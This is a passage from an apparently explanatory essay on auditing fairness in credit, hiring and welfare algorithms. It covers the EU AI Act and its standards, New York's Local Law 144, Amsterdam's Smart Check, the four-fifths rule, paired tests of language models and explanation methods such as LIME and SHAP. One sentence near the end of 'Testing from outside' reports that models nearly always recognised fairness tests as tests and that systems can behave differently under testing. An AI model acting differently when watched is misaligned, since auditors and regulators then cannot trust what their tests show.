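Before launch, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most high-risk uses that affect people's rights, including credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself. Mittelstadt calls self-assessment weaker than a check by an outsider. He puts some hope in equality bodies, which can demand the provider's documents and, if these aren't enough, ask the national regulator to have the system tested. The refused applicant has no such power, but she could complain to an equality body or use Article 86, the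 Act's separate right to an explanation.

### Waiting for the standards

European standards are voluntary, but providers have a strong incentive to follow them. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A regulator can still challenge the provider, but would have to show what was wrong. Without the standard, a lender has to work out for itself what counts as "sufficiently representative" data and persuade the regulator that it is right.

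Most of these standards don't exist yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked in May 2023 for them to be ready by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. Partly for this reason, the EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The amendment moved the start date of the rules for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into regulated products will follow in August 2028. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the delay only buys the EU time.

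Only the standard on quality management is finished. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), published by Europe's trade union confederation, reports that the draft failed to get enough support in a consultation that closed in January 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records that CEN and CENELEC adopted a final version on 12 July and that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. A lender that follows it is presumed to have a proper quality management system, but not to have data free of bias, because the standards on datasets and bias are still drafts.

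There is also some dispute about who writes the standards. Mittelstadt notes that manufacturers play a central role, while civil society groups often lack the money and staff to take part and may attend only as observers. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the development of EU AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

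### Who picks the number

The draft clauses on testing require the lender to have a limit but don't specify one. Suppose one lender allows a gap of 2 points between men and women and measures 3. It fails its own test and must record and correct the failure. Another lender allows 15 points, measures 14 and passes. The second lender has the better compliance record, although its gap is nearly five times as large. It might still be breaking discrimination law, and a good auditor would ask how it chose 15, but the clause itself gives her little basis for judging the answer.

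The lender also has to decide what to measure. Under the draft, a system's requirements must not conflict, but fairness measures often do. For example, equal approval rates and equal error rates can conflict when men and women repay at different rates. The lender then has to drop one of these requirements, and the draft doesn't specify which.

The bias standard may not settle this either. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the November 2026 draft, describes its scope as including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". Much therefore depends on what the lender wants. If its specification treats postcodes as a legitimate sign of risk, lower scores for one side of the river might not count as unwanted. Danish Standards is more open about this. Its specification on bias gives no guidance on what is fair and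 leaves readers to decide with the help of the law and their own values. The related draft on datasets, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, is meant to include ways of measuring how representative data are, but these don't themselves limit how unrepresentative the data can be.

Mittelstadt predicted in 2024 that the standards would offer methods for measuring inequality without settling how much of it is legal or ethical, and so far he seems to be right. He thinks standards bodies avoid such questions partly because few people believe these bodies are entitled to answer them. That worry is reasonable, since women refused a loan would have good reason to object if a committee made up largely of companies had fixed 15 points as the acceptable gap for every lender in Europe. A single figure would also suit some uses badly, because a gap that is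 tolerable in a system for sorting job adverts might not be tolerable in one that allocates kidneys.

Requiring the lender to choose a limit is still useful. The lender has to choose before it sees the results and take responsibility for the choice, so an equality body can later ask it to justify a limit of 15 points. But a certificate of compliance shows only that the lender kept to its own definition of fairness, so it doesn't prove that the lender is fair.

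### Sealing the rule in advance

A process audit also depends on records that the lender wrote and could have altered. Suppose the lender's files show a cut-off of 90%, but it quietly approves a director's cousin at 84%. An auditor who samples a few hundred decisions could easily miss this.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes combining two tools from cryptography to make this kind of cheating detectable without requiring the lender to publish its model.

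The first is a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The lender runs its complete rule, including the model and the cut-off, through a public mathematical function along with a long random number, and publishes the resulting short code. Nobody can work out the rule from the code. If the lender later changes even one digit of the rule, the code will no longer match.

The second is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A common illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind friend who suspects they are identical. He hides them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you would be guessing, with about a one-in-a-million chance of being right 20 times in a row. After 20 correct answers he has very good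 reason to believe that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which one is red. Mathematicians can build similar proofs for computations.

The lender would use these tools as follows:

1. Before taking any applications, it publishes a commitment to its rule.
2. When the woman applies, it makes a second commitment to her data and gives her what she needs to check that the envelope contains her own entries.
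3. It runs the model and sends her the result, with a zero-knowledge proof that this result comes from applying the sealed rule to her sealed data.
4. She, or a charity acting for her, checks the proof with a public program. If the lender had used a different rule for her, the check would fail.
5. If a court later orders the lender to reveal its rule, the court can check that it matches the code published at the start.

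Some decisions also involve chance, such as a visa lottery or a random selection of tax returns to inspect. An organisation could rig these by drawing numbers repeatedly until its favourites won. To prevent this, Kroll and colleagues propose that it commit to a secret number in advance and combine it with a number from a public event that it can't control. They discuss the American visa lottery, whose 2011 results the government had to cancel because a programming error meant that most of the winners had applied in the first two days.

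All this would prove that the lender applied one rule to everybody, which matters to the applicant. It would rule out favours for a director's relatives, for example. It wouldn't show that the rule was good or that the data were right. A lender that takes off 10 points for living north of the river could prove that it does so to everyone there. And if the data still listed a debt the applicant had paid off years ago, the proof would still pass.

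Kroll and colleagues knew this, and suggested that an organisation could also prove facts about the rule itself, for instance that it doesn't use race as an input. Later researchers have extended the idea to measures of fairness. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) produces a certificate for an individual customer, proving how far her other entries could vary, whatever her sex or race, before the model's decision would change. The method works only on fairly small neural networks. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) deals with groups. A lender could use it to prove that approval rates for men and women stay within a stated distance of each other, and the researchers report that it can handle networks with tens of millions of parameters.

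These proofs are stronger evidence than a signed test report, because the lender can't invent the result. But someone still has to choose the measure and the limit. A model could be proved to have equal approval rates even if it judges women little better than chance. And if the lender can choose which applications the proof covers, it can leave out those that would worsen the result. OATH addresses this by checking the decisions that real customers received.

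### What happened in New York

New York City already requires audits of the automated tools that employers use to choose whom to hire or promote, under Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. An independent auditor must examine the tool within the year before its use. The employer must tell candidates that it uses the tool and publish a summary of the audit results, including the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects different groups. The city can fine an employer $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

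In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if it largely replaces human judgement, for instance if an employer gives its score more weight than anything else. Employers decide for themselves whether this describes them, and one that lets a recruiter glance at each score may decide that it doesn't need an audit. So when the investigators found nothing on a website, they couldn't tell whether the employer had no tool, had one that fell outside the law or was ignoring the law. The researchers call this "null compliance", and a regulator would have the same difficulty.

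The regulator doesn't seem to have tried very hard. In a December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement, the New York State Comptroller found that the city's consumer and worker protection department had received only two complaints about these hiring tools in about two years. The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one apparent violation, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. When the staff called the city's helpline to report problems with hiring tools, operators misdirected most of the calls.

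Two complaints in a city with millions of workers are very weak evidence of how fair the tools are. A candidate who doesn't know that software rejected her has no reason to complain about it. If employers don't post notices, a department that waits for complaints is unlikely to discover either the missing notices or the problem with waiting.

Local Law 144 also doesn't set a minimum impact ratio. An employer whose tool selects Black candidates half as often as white ones can publish this figure and keep using the tool without violating that law. Other laws against discrimination still apply, and the published figure could be used as evidence under them, so employers with bad results have a reason to decide that Local Law 144 doesn't cover them.

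New York is therefore a poor test of whether process audits work, since few employers visibly went through one. It better shows what happens when a law lets companies decide whether they need an audit and nobody checks.

### What happened in Amsterdam

Amsterdam did nearly everything that supporters of process audits recommend when it developed Smart Check, a model meant to pick out welfare applications to investigate for possible errors or fraud. The city had good reason to be careful, because the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families, many from migrant backgrounds, of childcare benefit fraud. Guo, Geiger and Braun (2025) describe the project in *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, an investigation for MIT Technology Review with the newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

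The team trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out nationality, gender, age and entries that might act as proxies for ethnicity. It chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff could see how much each one counted. The city consulted outside experts and a council that represents people on benefits, and went ahead even though the council opposed the project.

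When the team tested the first version, it found that the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants. The team then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others. The model learns from a case with a weight of two as if it had appeared twice. In further tests on past cases, the gap had nearly disappeared.

The city then tried Smart Check on real applications for about three months in 2023. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did, without being better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city had promised to stop unless the model treated people fairly and worked better than its staff, and it ended the project in November 2023.

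The training data may be part of the reason. The model learned from people already selected for investigation, who probably differ from ordinary applicants. Weights that balance the errors among the people investigated may not balance them among ordinary applicants.

An auditor who examined Smart Check just before the pilot would have found careful records, sensible exclusions, outside advice and a successful bias correction, and would probably have passed it. The model was readable, so she could also have examined its inputs and their effects, but this readability didn't reveal the problem before the live test did.

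Defenders of process audits can fairly reply that the live test was part of the process. The city had planned it, decided in advance what counted as failure and stopped when the model failed, so a biased model did only limited harm. The EU's draft standard likewise calls for providers to keep validating a system after development. But this defence depends on testing the results and on the city being willing to act on them. A lender that had shareholders and had already spent a five-year budget might have found it harder to stop.

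The council's objection is harder to account for in an audit. An auditor can confirm that the city consulted welfare recipients and recorded their views. The draft standard doesn't require even that much, since providers only "should consider" consulting people about fundamental rights. In Amsterdam, the people consulted opposed the project, and the city continued it until the measured results were poor.

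### Audit-washing

Critics fear that companies will use audits mainly to protect themselves. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* calls this "audit-washing", by analogy with greenwashing. In one of its examples, HireVue advertised that its hiring software had passed a civil rights audit. Critics questioned how independent the auditor was and how much of the software it had examined, and anyone who wanted to read the audit had to sign a confidentiality agreement. In another, Google submitted a privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which courts had ruled against several of its services.

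*Fairness Audits as Theater*, a 2026 essay, adds that a company can choose the fairness measure that favours it. Our lender's model might approve men and women at equal rates but make errors at different rates for each. An auditor paid by the lender has some reason to report the first result and play down the second. The lender can then cite its certificate in answer to every complaint, and a refused applicant may find it harder to get a hearing than if there had been no audit.

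The usual reply is that financial auditing once had the same weaknesses. When English law first required company audits in the nineteenth century, auditors had no common standards, training or professional status, according to the German Marshall Fund. After the crash of 1929, American law required public companies to have independent audits, and investors can now sue auditors who miss false statements. On this view, AI audits need independent auditors, agreed standards and penalties for both the company and the auditor. The AI Act begins to do this by setting fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking its high-risk rules.

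This is a good answer to the HireVue case, where a properly independent auditor with a reputation to lose would have made a difference, but it doesn't fully answer the other complaints. Local Law 144 already required independent auditors and provided for fines, but neither had much effect where employers could decide that the law didn't apply to them. Financial auditors can also rely on accounting rules that define profit, an advantage AI auditors lack. An independent auditor who visits the lender with the 15-point limit can confirm that the lender set the limit, tested against it and passed. But even if she is honest and the fines are heavy, she has no standard by which to fail the lender unless a law or a regulator has said how large a gap is too large.

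## What testing the outputs can show

American employment regulators have long used the four-fifths rule as a rough test of whether a gap between groups is too large. The rule compares two groups by dividing the lower selection rate by the higher, and treats a result below 0.80 as a warning sign. Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply to our lender, which approves 60 of the men (30%) and 21 of the women (21%). The result, called the impact ratio, is 0.70, which is below the threshold.

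The auditor needs only a list of decisions and each applicant's sex to work this out.

### The four-fifths rule

The rule comes from hiring guidelines that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978. It wasn't written for loans, but the same calculation works for any decision to approve or refuse. The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines calls it a rule of thumb for drawing the agencies' attention to serious gaps. An employer with a ratio below 0.80 may be able to justify the gap, and one with a higher ratio may still be discriminating.

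In one of the EEOC's examples, an employer rejects anyone with an arrest record, which rules out 10% of Hispanic people and 4% of other white people. The rule leaves 90% of one group and 96% of the other, so the ratio is 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold. But Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected, and the agencies would count this as adverse impact. A lender that approves nearly everyone could likewise have a high ratio while rejecting one group much more often than another.

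Our lender has the opposite problem, because its gap might be luck. A significance test asks how often a lender that treated men and women alike would show a gap this large by chance. Overall, the lender approved 81 of 300 people, or 27%. If that were the true rate for both sexes, the usual formula gives:

z = (0.30 − 0.21) / √(0.27 × 0.73 × (1/200 + 1/100)) ≈ 1.66

The denominator, about 0.054, is how much the gap would typically vary by chance. The actual gap is 1.66 times as large. Chance alone would produce a ratio at least this large about 10% of the time, and the conventional cutoff for statistical significance is 5%, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.96. So the lender fails the four-fifths rule, but its gap isn't statistically significant. With ten times as many applicants and the same percentages, z would be about 5.2, and chance would not be a plausible explanation.

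The EEOC gave the rule of thumb priority over significance tests because, with few applicants, even a large real gap often isn't statistically significant. It also warned against reading much into small numbers. If an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, the Black hiring rate is 0.75 times the white rate, but hiring one more Black applicant in place of a white one would make the Black rate higher. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* shows that the rule can often lead to large errors, both finding disparities that don't exist and missing ones that do. If our lender's underlying approval rate were 30% for both sexes, chance alone would still put the women's observed rate below four-fifths of the men's about one time in eight.

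The rule has lost much of its official support. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of employment law. In December the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding them, according to *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026), a report from the human resources association SHRM. An auditor can still calculate the ratio, but she has one fewer official standard to hold a company to.

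### Good borrowers refused

The lender may reply that it approves fewer people in one group because fewer of them would repay. To check this, the auditor compares the model's mistakes in each group. She needs to know who would repay, including people the lender would normally refuse, so suppose the lender approved everyone for a month and recorded who repaid.

In this kind of test a "positive" is bad news, as in medicine. Here it means that the model predicts default and the lender would refuse. Four quantities matter:

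- The base rate (p) is the share of a group who would default.
- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of refused people who would have defaulted.
- The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves.
- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who would have repaid whom the lender refuses.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses an equation that ties them together:

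FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each side of the river, and 20% of those in the south and 40% of those in the north would default. On both sides, 70% of the applicants the model predicts will default would do so (a PPV of 0.7), and the model misses 30% of those who would default (an FNR of 0.3).

| | South | North |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 200 | 400 |
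| Would default, and the lender refuses them | 140 | 280 |
| Everyone the lender refuses | 200 | 400 |
| Would repay, but the lender refuses them | 60 | 120 |
| Everyone who would repay | 800 | 600 |
| False-positive rate | 7.5% | 20% |

In the south, the lender refuses 70% of the 200 people who would default, which is 140 people. Those 140 make up 70% of its refusals there, so it refuses 200 people in total, 60 of whom would have repaid. Those 60 are 7.5% of the 800 good borrowers. The same calculation gives 20% in the north, so a good borrower there is more than two and a half times as likely to be refused as one in the south.

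The lender can't fix this while keeping the other two figures equal. If it kept the PPV at 0.7 and cut the northern false-positive rate to 7.5%, it would have to approve about 74% of the northerners who would default. A more accurate model for northerners would help, but refusals would then no longer predict default equally well on both sides of the river.

Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who didn't reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high risk. Northpointe, which made the tool, replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. The disputed Florida data covered 6,150 Black and white defendants, and 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white ones reoffended. If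 PPV and FNR are equal for both groups in the equation, this difference in base rates alone makes the false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores themselves, before anyone sets a cut-off. They considered three conditions. First, scores should be calibrated within each group, so that about 83% of northerners who score 83% repay, and likewise for southerners. Second, people who would repay should have the same average score in both groups, and third, so should people who would default.

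To see why these conditions conflict, suppose that on both sides of the river, people who would repay score 85% on average and people who would default score 60%. In the south, where 80% repay, the average score is 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 60 = 80%, which matches the share who repay, as calibration requires. In the north, where 60% repay, it is 0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 60 = 75%, so the scores are 15 points too high on average. Lowering them would restore the match but break at least one of the other two conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues found that all three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly. Even meeting all three approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

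The proof applies to any way of assigning scores, including a panel of loan officers, so returning to human decisions wouldn't remove the conflict. Explaining the model wouldn't either, because the conflict doesn't depend on how the model works.

### Somebody has to choose

The auditor can report that a refusal is equally reliable on both sides of the river, which supports the lender, and that good northern borrowers are refused far more often than good southern ones, which supports its critics. Which finding matters more depends partly on how badly a wrong refusal hurts someone and whether the northerners' higher default rate reflects past discrimination or faulty labels.

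Bambauer and Zarsky (2025), in *Fair-Enough AI*, complain that lawmakers have avoided choosing between accuracy, privacy and freedom from bias. Official guidance promises all three without ranking them, and companies are then criticised for whichever one they fall short on. They imagine a court choosing between three tools for deciding which defendants to release before trial. One is accurate but more often overstates the risk for Black and male defendants, another makes slightly more errors but spreads them evenly across groups, and the third avoids both problems by using more sensitive personal data. They think that where the law sets no priority, a developer who has weighed such trade-offs carefully should pass as "fair enough".

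This seems reasonable for a developer who has weighed them, but it leaves the choice with the company that profits from the system. *Fairness Audits as Theater* suggests a more demanding approach, in which some measures are treated as alarms. For example, a company whose false-positive rate for one group was more than 20% higher than for others couldn't launch without a written justification. Our lender's northern rate is 167% higher, so it would have to write one, though it might have a good justification.

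### An equally accurate model with a smaller gap

Sometimes the lender can reduce a bias without giving up anything else. Bambauer and Zarsky distinguish such biases from those that a developer can reduce only by accepting a trade-off. To find out which kind it has, the lender can train, say, 50 models on the same records with different inputs, settings and random starting numbers, then compare them on loans that weren't used to train any of them.

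Suppose two of the models predict repayment equally well. One approves 30% of men and 21% of women. The other approves 29% of men and 25% of women, an impact ratio of 0.86. The lender would struggle to defend using the first, and a regulator could say so without knowing how either model works. In an edition of its hiring guidelines, on the page before *Information on impact* (2010), the EEOC asks employers to look for such alternatives. If someone shows an employer a procedure with less adverse impact and substantial evidence that it works for the same job, the employer should investigate it.

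This is probably the strongest example of an audit doing what people often expect an explanation to do. But the smallest gap among 50 models may be partly luck, so the lender should check that model again on fresh records. Amsterdam's corrected welfare model looked balanced on past cases but not in its live pilot. The lender also can't be sure that two models are equally accurate without knowing whether the people it refused would have repaid.

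The new model would reject some men whom the old one would have approved. They might want to know why, and hearing that the old model had a wider gap between men and women wouldn't explain what was wrong with their applications.

### Changing one entry

Comparing groups leaves doubt about whether the men and women who applied were otherwise alike. A paired test removes much of this doubt by running the same application twice with one detail changed.

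Long before language models existed, researchers tested human employers by sending them fictitious applications under different names. In the largest such experiment, with about 83,000 applications to Fortune 500 companies, employers called back applicants with distinctively white names 1.6 percentage points more often than those with distinctively Black names, after adjusting for the employer and the type of job. Testers can run the same kind of experiment on a model far more cheaply.

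A model that doesn't use sex as an input will always pass a paired test that changes only the applicant's sex. But other entries, such as a gap in employment after the birth of a child, can act as proxies for sex. To find out whether the model takes off points for the gap, the tester has to change that entry too. If it does, the tester must then decide whether a lender may count the gap.

The changed entry may also be associated with other differences between applicants. Bambauer and Zarsky discuss a test of an online lender that used three fictional applicants who were identical except for their university. The lender offered a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, a higher price than a graduate of New York University. Critics saw racial bias, but the two universities also differ in their students' entrance scores and later incomes. Bambauer and Zarsky ask whether the accusation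 would still be justified if the lender offered the Howard graduate's rate to graduates of the University of Idaho, a mostly white university whose students have similar prospects to Howard's. Three applicants are also far too few to support much of a conclusion about a lender.

### Language models that screen people

Employers and lenders can also ask a language model to judge an application. Most recent audits of these models use paired tests, and their results conflict.

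*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is the largest comparison across models. It tested each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of job candidates who differed only in having a distinctively Black or white name, asking for a yes or no to a phone interview. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, only the white-named candidate got a yes in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate did in 443. The gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names was slightly larger than the human one. Every later model showed either no significant gap or one in favour of Black names, of up to 3.01 points. Similarly, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men, while most later models favoured women, by as much as 5.8 points. The study includes only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence about that generation as a whole.

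The totals also hide many differences within individual pairs. For Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the gap of 3.01 points, the two candidates got different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Most of these differences cancelled out in the total, because the model preferred the Black name in some pairs and the white name in others. Some may be random variation rather than a response to race. But if a candidate loses an interview because of her name, another candidate's gain doesn't make up for her loss.

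Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found almost no effect of names in more recent models. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, covering hiring, lending and emergency medicine. The models had to rate applicants, make yes-or-no decisions or rank four applicants at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. A candidate's place in the list had at least as large an effect as any they measured for race. However, they used only 12 basic profiles in each field, and their ranking tests for lending and medicine could have missed a bias as large as the one an earlier study reported.

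Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, got a very different result for mortgages. They took real applications from mostly Black, mostly Hispanic or heavily Asian neighbourhoods and made a second version of each. They kept the applicant's finances the same but replaced the neighbourhood's minority share and relative income with those of a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area with a similar income level. They ran the 8,373 pairs through four small models that anyone can download. Three refused the minority-neighbourhood versions significantly more often. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 8B refused 54.7% of applications from Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York and 34.0% of the white-neighbourhood versions of the same applications.

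The fourth model, Mistral 7B, made nearly the same decisions for both versions. But when it refused both, it tended to give more reasons for refusing the minority-neighbourhood version. Instructions to avoid bias didn't reliably help in any model and sometimes widened the gap.

The two lending results may conflict less than they seem to. Agarwal and colleagues gave the models the percentage of the neighbourhood that belonged to minorities, which is a much stronger hint than a name, and a sensible lender wouldn't include that figure. They also used older and smaller models, and only applications real lenders had refused. Still, a lender that put neighbourhood figures into such a model couldn't take much reassurance from a test that changed only names.

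### The prompt and the question

An audit's result can also depend on what the tester asks the model to produce. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five models then estimated a salary, suggested jobs and wrote a short recommendation for each version. Every model gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. For GPT-4o mini acting as a recruiter, the difference was $899. The lists of suggested jobs differed only slightly in their number of managerial posts.

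Part of the salary gap came from wording, because the male versions described the candidate with words like "decisive" and the female ones with words like "empathetic". In a smaller test on 300 résumés with identical wording, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but only one of four acting as a senior expert. An employer could therefore find that a model selects more women for interviews, as Gao and colleagues' findings would suggest, but still recommends paying them less.

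Bias can also enter at an earlier stage. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) had models write nearly a million summaries of 1,073 invented résumés, varying the candidates' names. The names mainly affected the summaries' assessments of the candidates, rather than their factual content. A recruiter who reads only the summary may make a biased decision that a test of the recruiter's own software would miss.

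Tests with artificial prompts can miss a bias that appears with realistic ones. Keita and colleagues cite experiments by Karvonen and Marks (2025) in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompt included realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. This gap is several times the largest racial gap that Gao and colleagues found with their bare one-word prompt.

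Another reported reversal has less support. Lukk's earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking applicants side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medicine and didn't find it. They seemed to have found a different one when Black candidates' ratings fell after they reworded the prompt. But the Black and white names in that comparison were attached to different applications, and the effect almost disappeared when they compared matching applications.

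### Testing from outside

Most of these researchers had no access to the models' training data, and some of the models are completely closed to outsiders. Similarly, an outside tester who can send applications to our lender's model could find that it penalises northern postcodes, or find the level of debt at which this applicant would have passed. But she would have to think of varying the postcode and the debt.

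If the lender uses 30 entries, she can easily change each one in turn. A penalty that applies only when two particular entries occur together is harder to find, because there are 435 possible pairs, each with many possible values. Unless the lender shares its records, she can't tell how many real applicants are refused loans because of the postcode penalty. She also can't tell whether biased labels caused the penalty.

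A tester who finds no bias needs to know whether her test would have detected one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked theirs by adding biases of known size to some rankings. When they added a large bias of 0.50, they measured 0.48. When they added one of 0.10, they measured 0.08, but with too much uncertainty to rule out zero. They recommend that other auditors run this check and test a model in every format in which a company will use it.

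A system can behave differently when someone is testing it, and the models in one study nearly always recognised obvious fairness tests as tests.

### What a fair average can hide

Equal approval rates for men and women, and for Black and white applicants, don't guarantee equal rates for Black women. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply for loans, and the lender approves 50 white men, 70 white women, 70 Black men and 50 Black women. It has approved 60% of each sex and 60% of each race. The impact ratios for sex and race are both 1.0, yet Black women get loans at only 71% of the rate for Black men. The EEOC didn't require employers to compare such subgroups, because it thought a neutral procedure with no gap by race or sex was unlikely to have one for a subgroup.

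An auditor can compare results across combinations of traits, but the groups soon become very small. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 combinations. With 3,000 applicants, the groups would average 75 people each, and some would have far fewer. If she tests all 40 at the 5% level, she should also expect about two false alarms even if the lender treats everyone alike.

She may not know who belongs to which group. If the lender never recorded race, she could guess it from names and addresses, but her mistakes would make the groups look more alike. Suppose the approval rates are again 30% and 21%, now for white and Black applicants respectively. If only 80% of the people she puts in each group belong there, and her mistakes are unrelated to who gets a loan, she will measure rates of about 28% and 23%. The measured impact ratio will be 0.81 instead of the true 0.70, which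 is high enough for the lender to pass the four-fifths rule.

Official data on these traits are also getting scarcer in the United States. *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (NPR, 2026) reports that the EEOC voted in December 2026 to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year. The commission's chair says the agency can still demand such data during an investigation. The Democratic commissioner who voted against the change says discrimination will be harder to prove. Investigators had often used the reports to decide which employers to look at.

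Even a good test result goes out of date. The OpenAI models that Gao and colleagues tested favoured white names in 2023, slightly favoured Black names in 2024 and showed no clear preference in 2026. A company that kept buying the newest version would have needed a new audit each time. The lender's applicants can also change while its model stays the same.

Finally, as with the caregiver assessment, one wrong entry barely changes a group's totals. If the lender approved 210 of 1,000 women and refused our applicant only because her file lists a debt she has paid off, correcting the file would raise the impact ratio from 0.700 to 0.703. A paired test that changed only her sex wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because both versions of her file would list the debt.

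## What explanations can show

A short letter might have revealed the mistake that the group totals and the paired test both missed. If the lender tells the applicant that a $6,000 debt counted most against her, and she paid off that debt years ago, she knows at once what went wrong. But someone first has to extract the true reason from a model that doesn't store its reasons in readable form.

Researchers have developed many post hoc methods for explaining a model's outputs. The best-known only require running the model many times, which takes little computation for a lender with a few dozen entries per applicant. So for ordinary loan data, explanations aren't especially hard to produce. How useful they are depends on what each method measures.

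### A simple copy of one small region

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, imitates a complex model with a simple one, but only for people who closely resemble the applicant. It works in five steps:

1. The program makes many copies of her file, each with a few entries changed.
2. It runs every copy through the lender's model and records the estimate.
3. It gives each copy a weight, so that copies closer to her real file count more.
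4. It looks for a short formula that adds up points for each entry and comes close to the model's estimates, above all for the copies with high weights.
5. It reports the points in that formula as the explanation.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of the field (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026), gives the weight as exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance between the copy and the real file, and σ is a width that the user chooses. A copy at distance σ counts 37% as much as the real file, and one twice as far away counts about 2%.

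The explanation can be right for cases close to hers and still mislead her. Say she owes $12,000, and each $1,000 she pays off would raise her 83% by one point until she owes $9,000, after which paying off more makes no difference. With a narrow width, LIME reports one point per $1,000. She works out that paying off $7,000 will bring her to 90%, does so, and is refused again at 86%. With a much wider width, the formula would average the two ranges and might give half a point per $1,000, which is wrong both above and below $9,000.

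Babic and colleagues use geometry to explain the problem. A straight line can touch a curve at one point and stay close to it nearby, but it can't follow the whole curve. For the same reason, the numbers that explain one applicant's refusal won't generally explain the next one's. LIME doesn't check for the error above by itself, but the lender can catch it by running her file again with $7,000 less debt before sending the letter, as Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed.

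### Sharing out the credit

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. A method called SHAP treats the entries in a file as the players and the model's score as the payoff.

In a model with two inputs, income and postcode, an applicant might score 0 points above a baseline with neither input, 10 with income alone, 20 with postcode alone, and 50 with both. The credit each input gets depends on which is added first, so the method averages over both orders.

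| Order | Income adds | Postcode adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 10 | 40 |
| Postcode first | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 20 | 30 |

The Shapley shares are 20 for income and 30 for postcode, and they add up to 50. For a model with n inputs, the share of input j is:

share of j = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v is the score when the program has only those inputs. The factor in front is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j. With two inputs, this fraction is always one half, as in the table.

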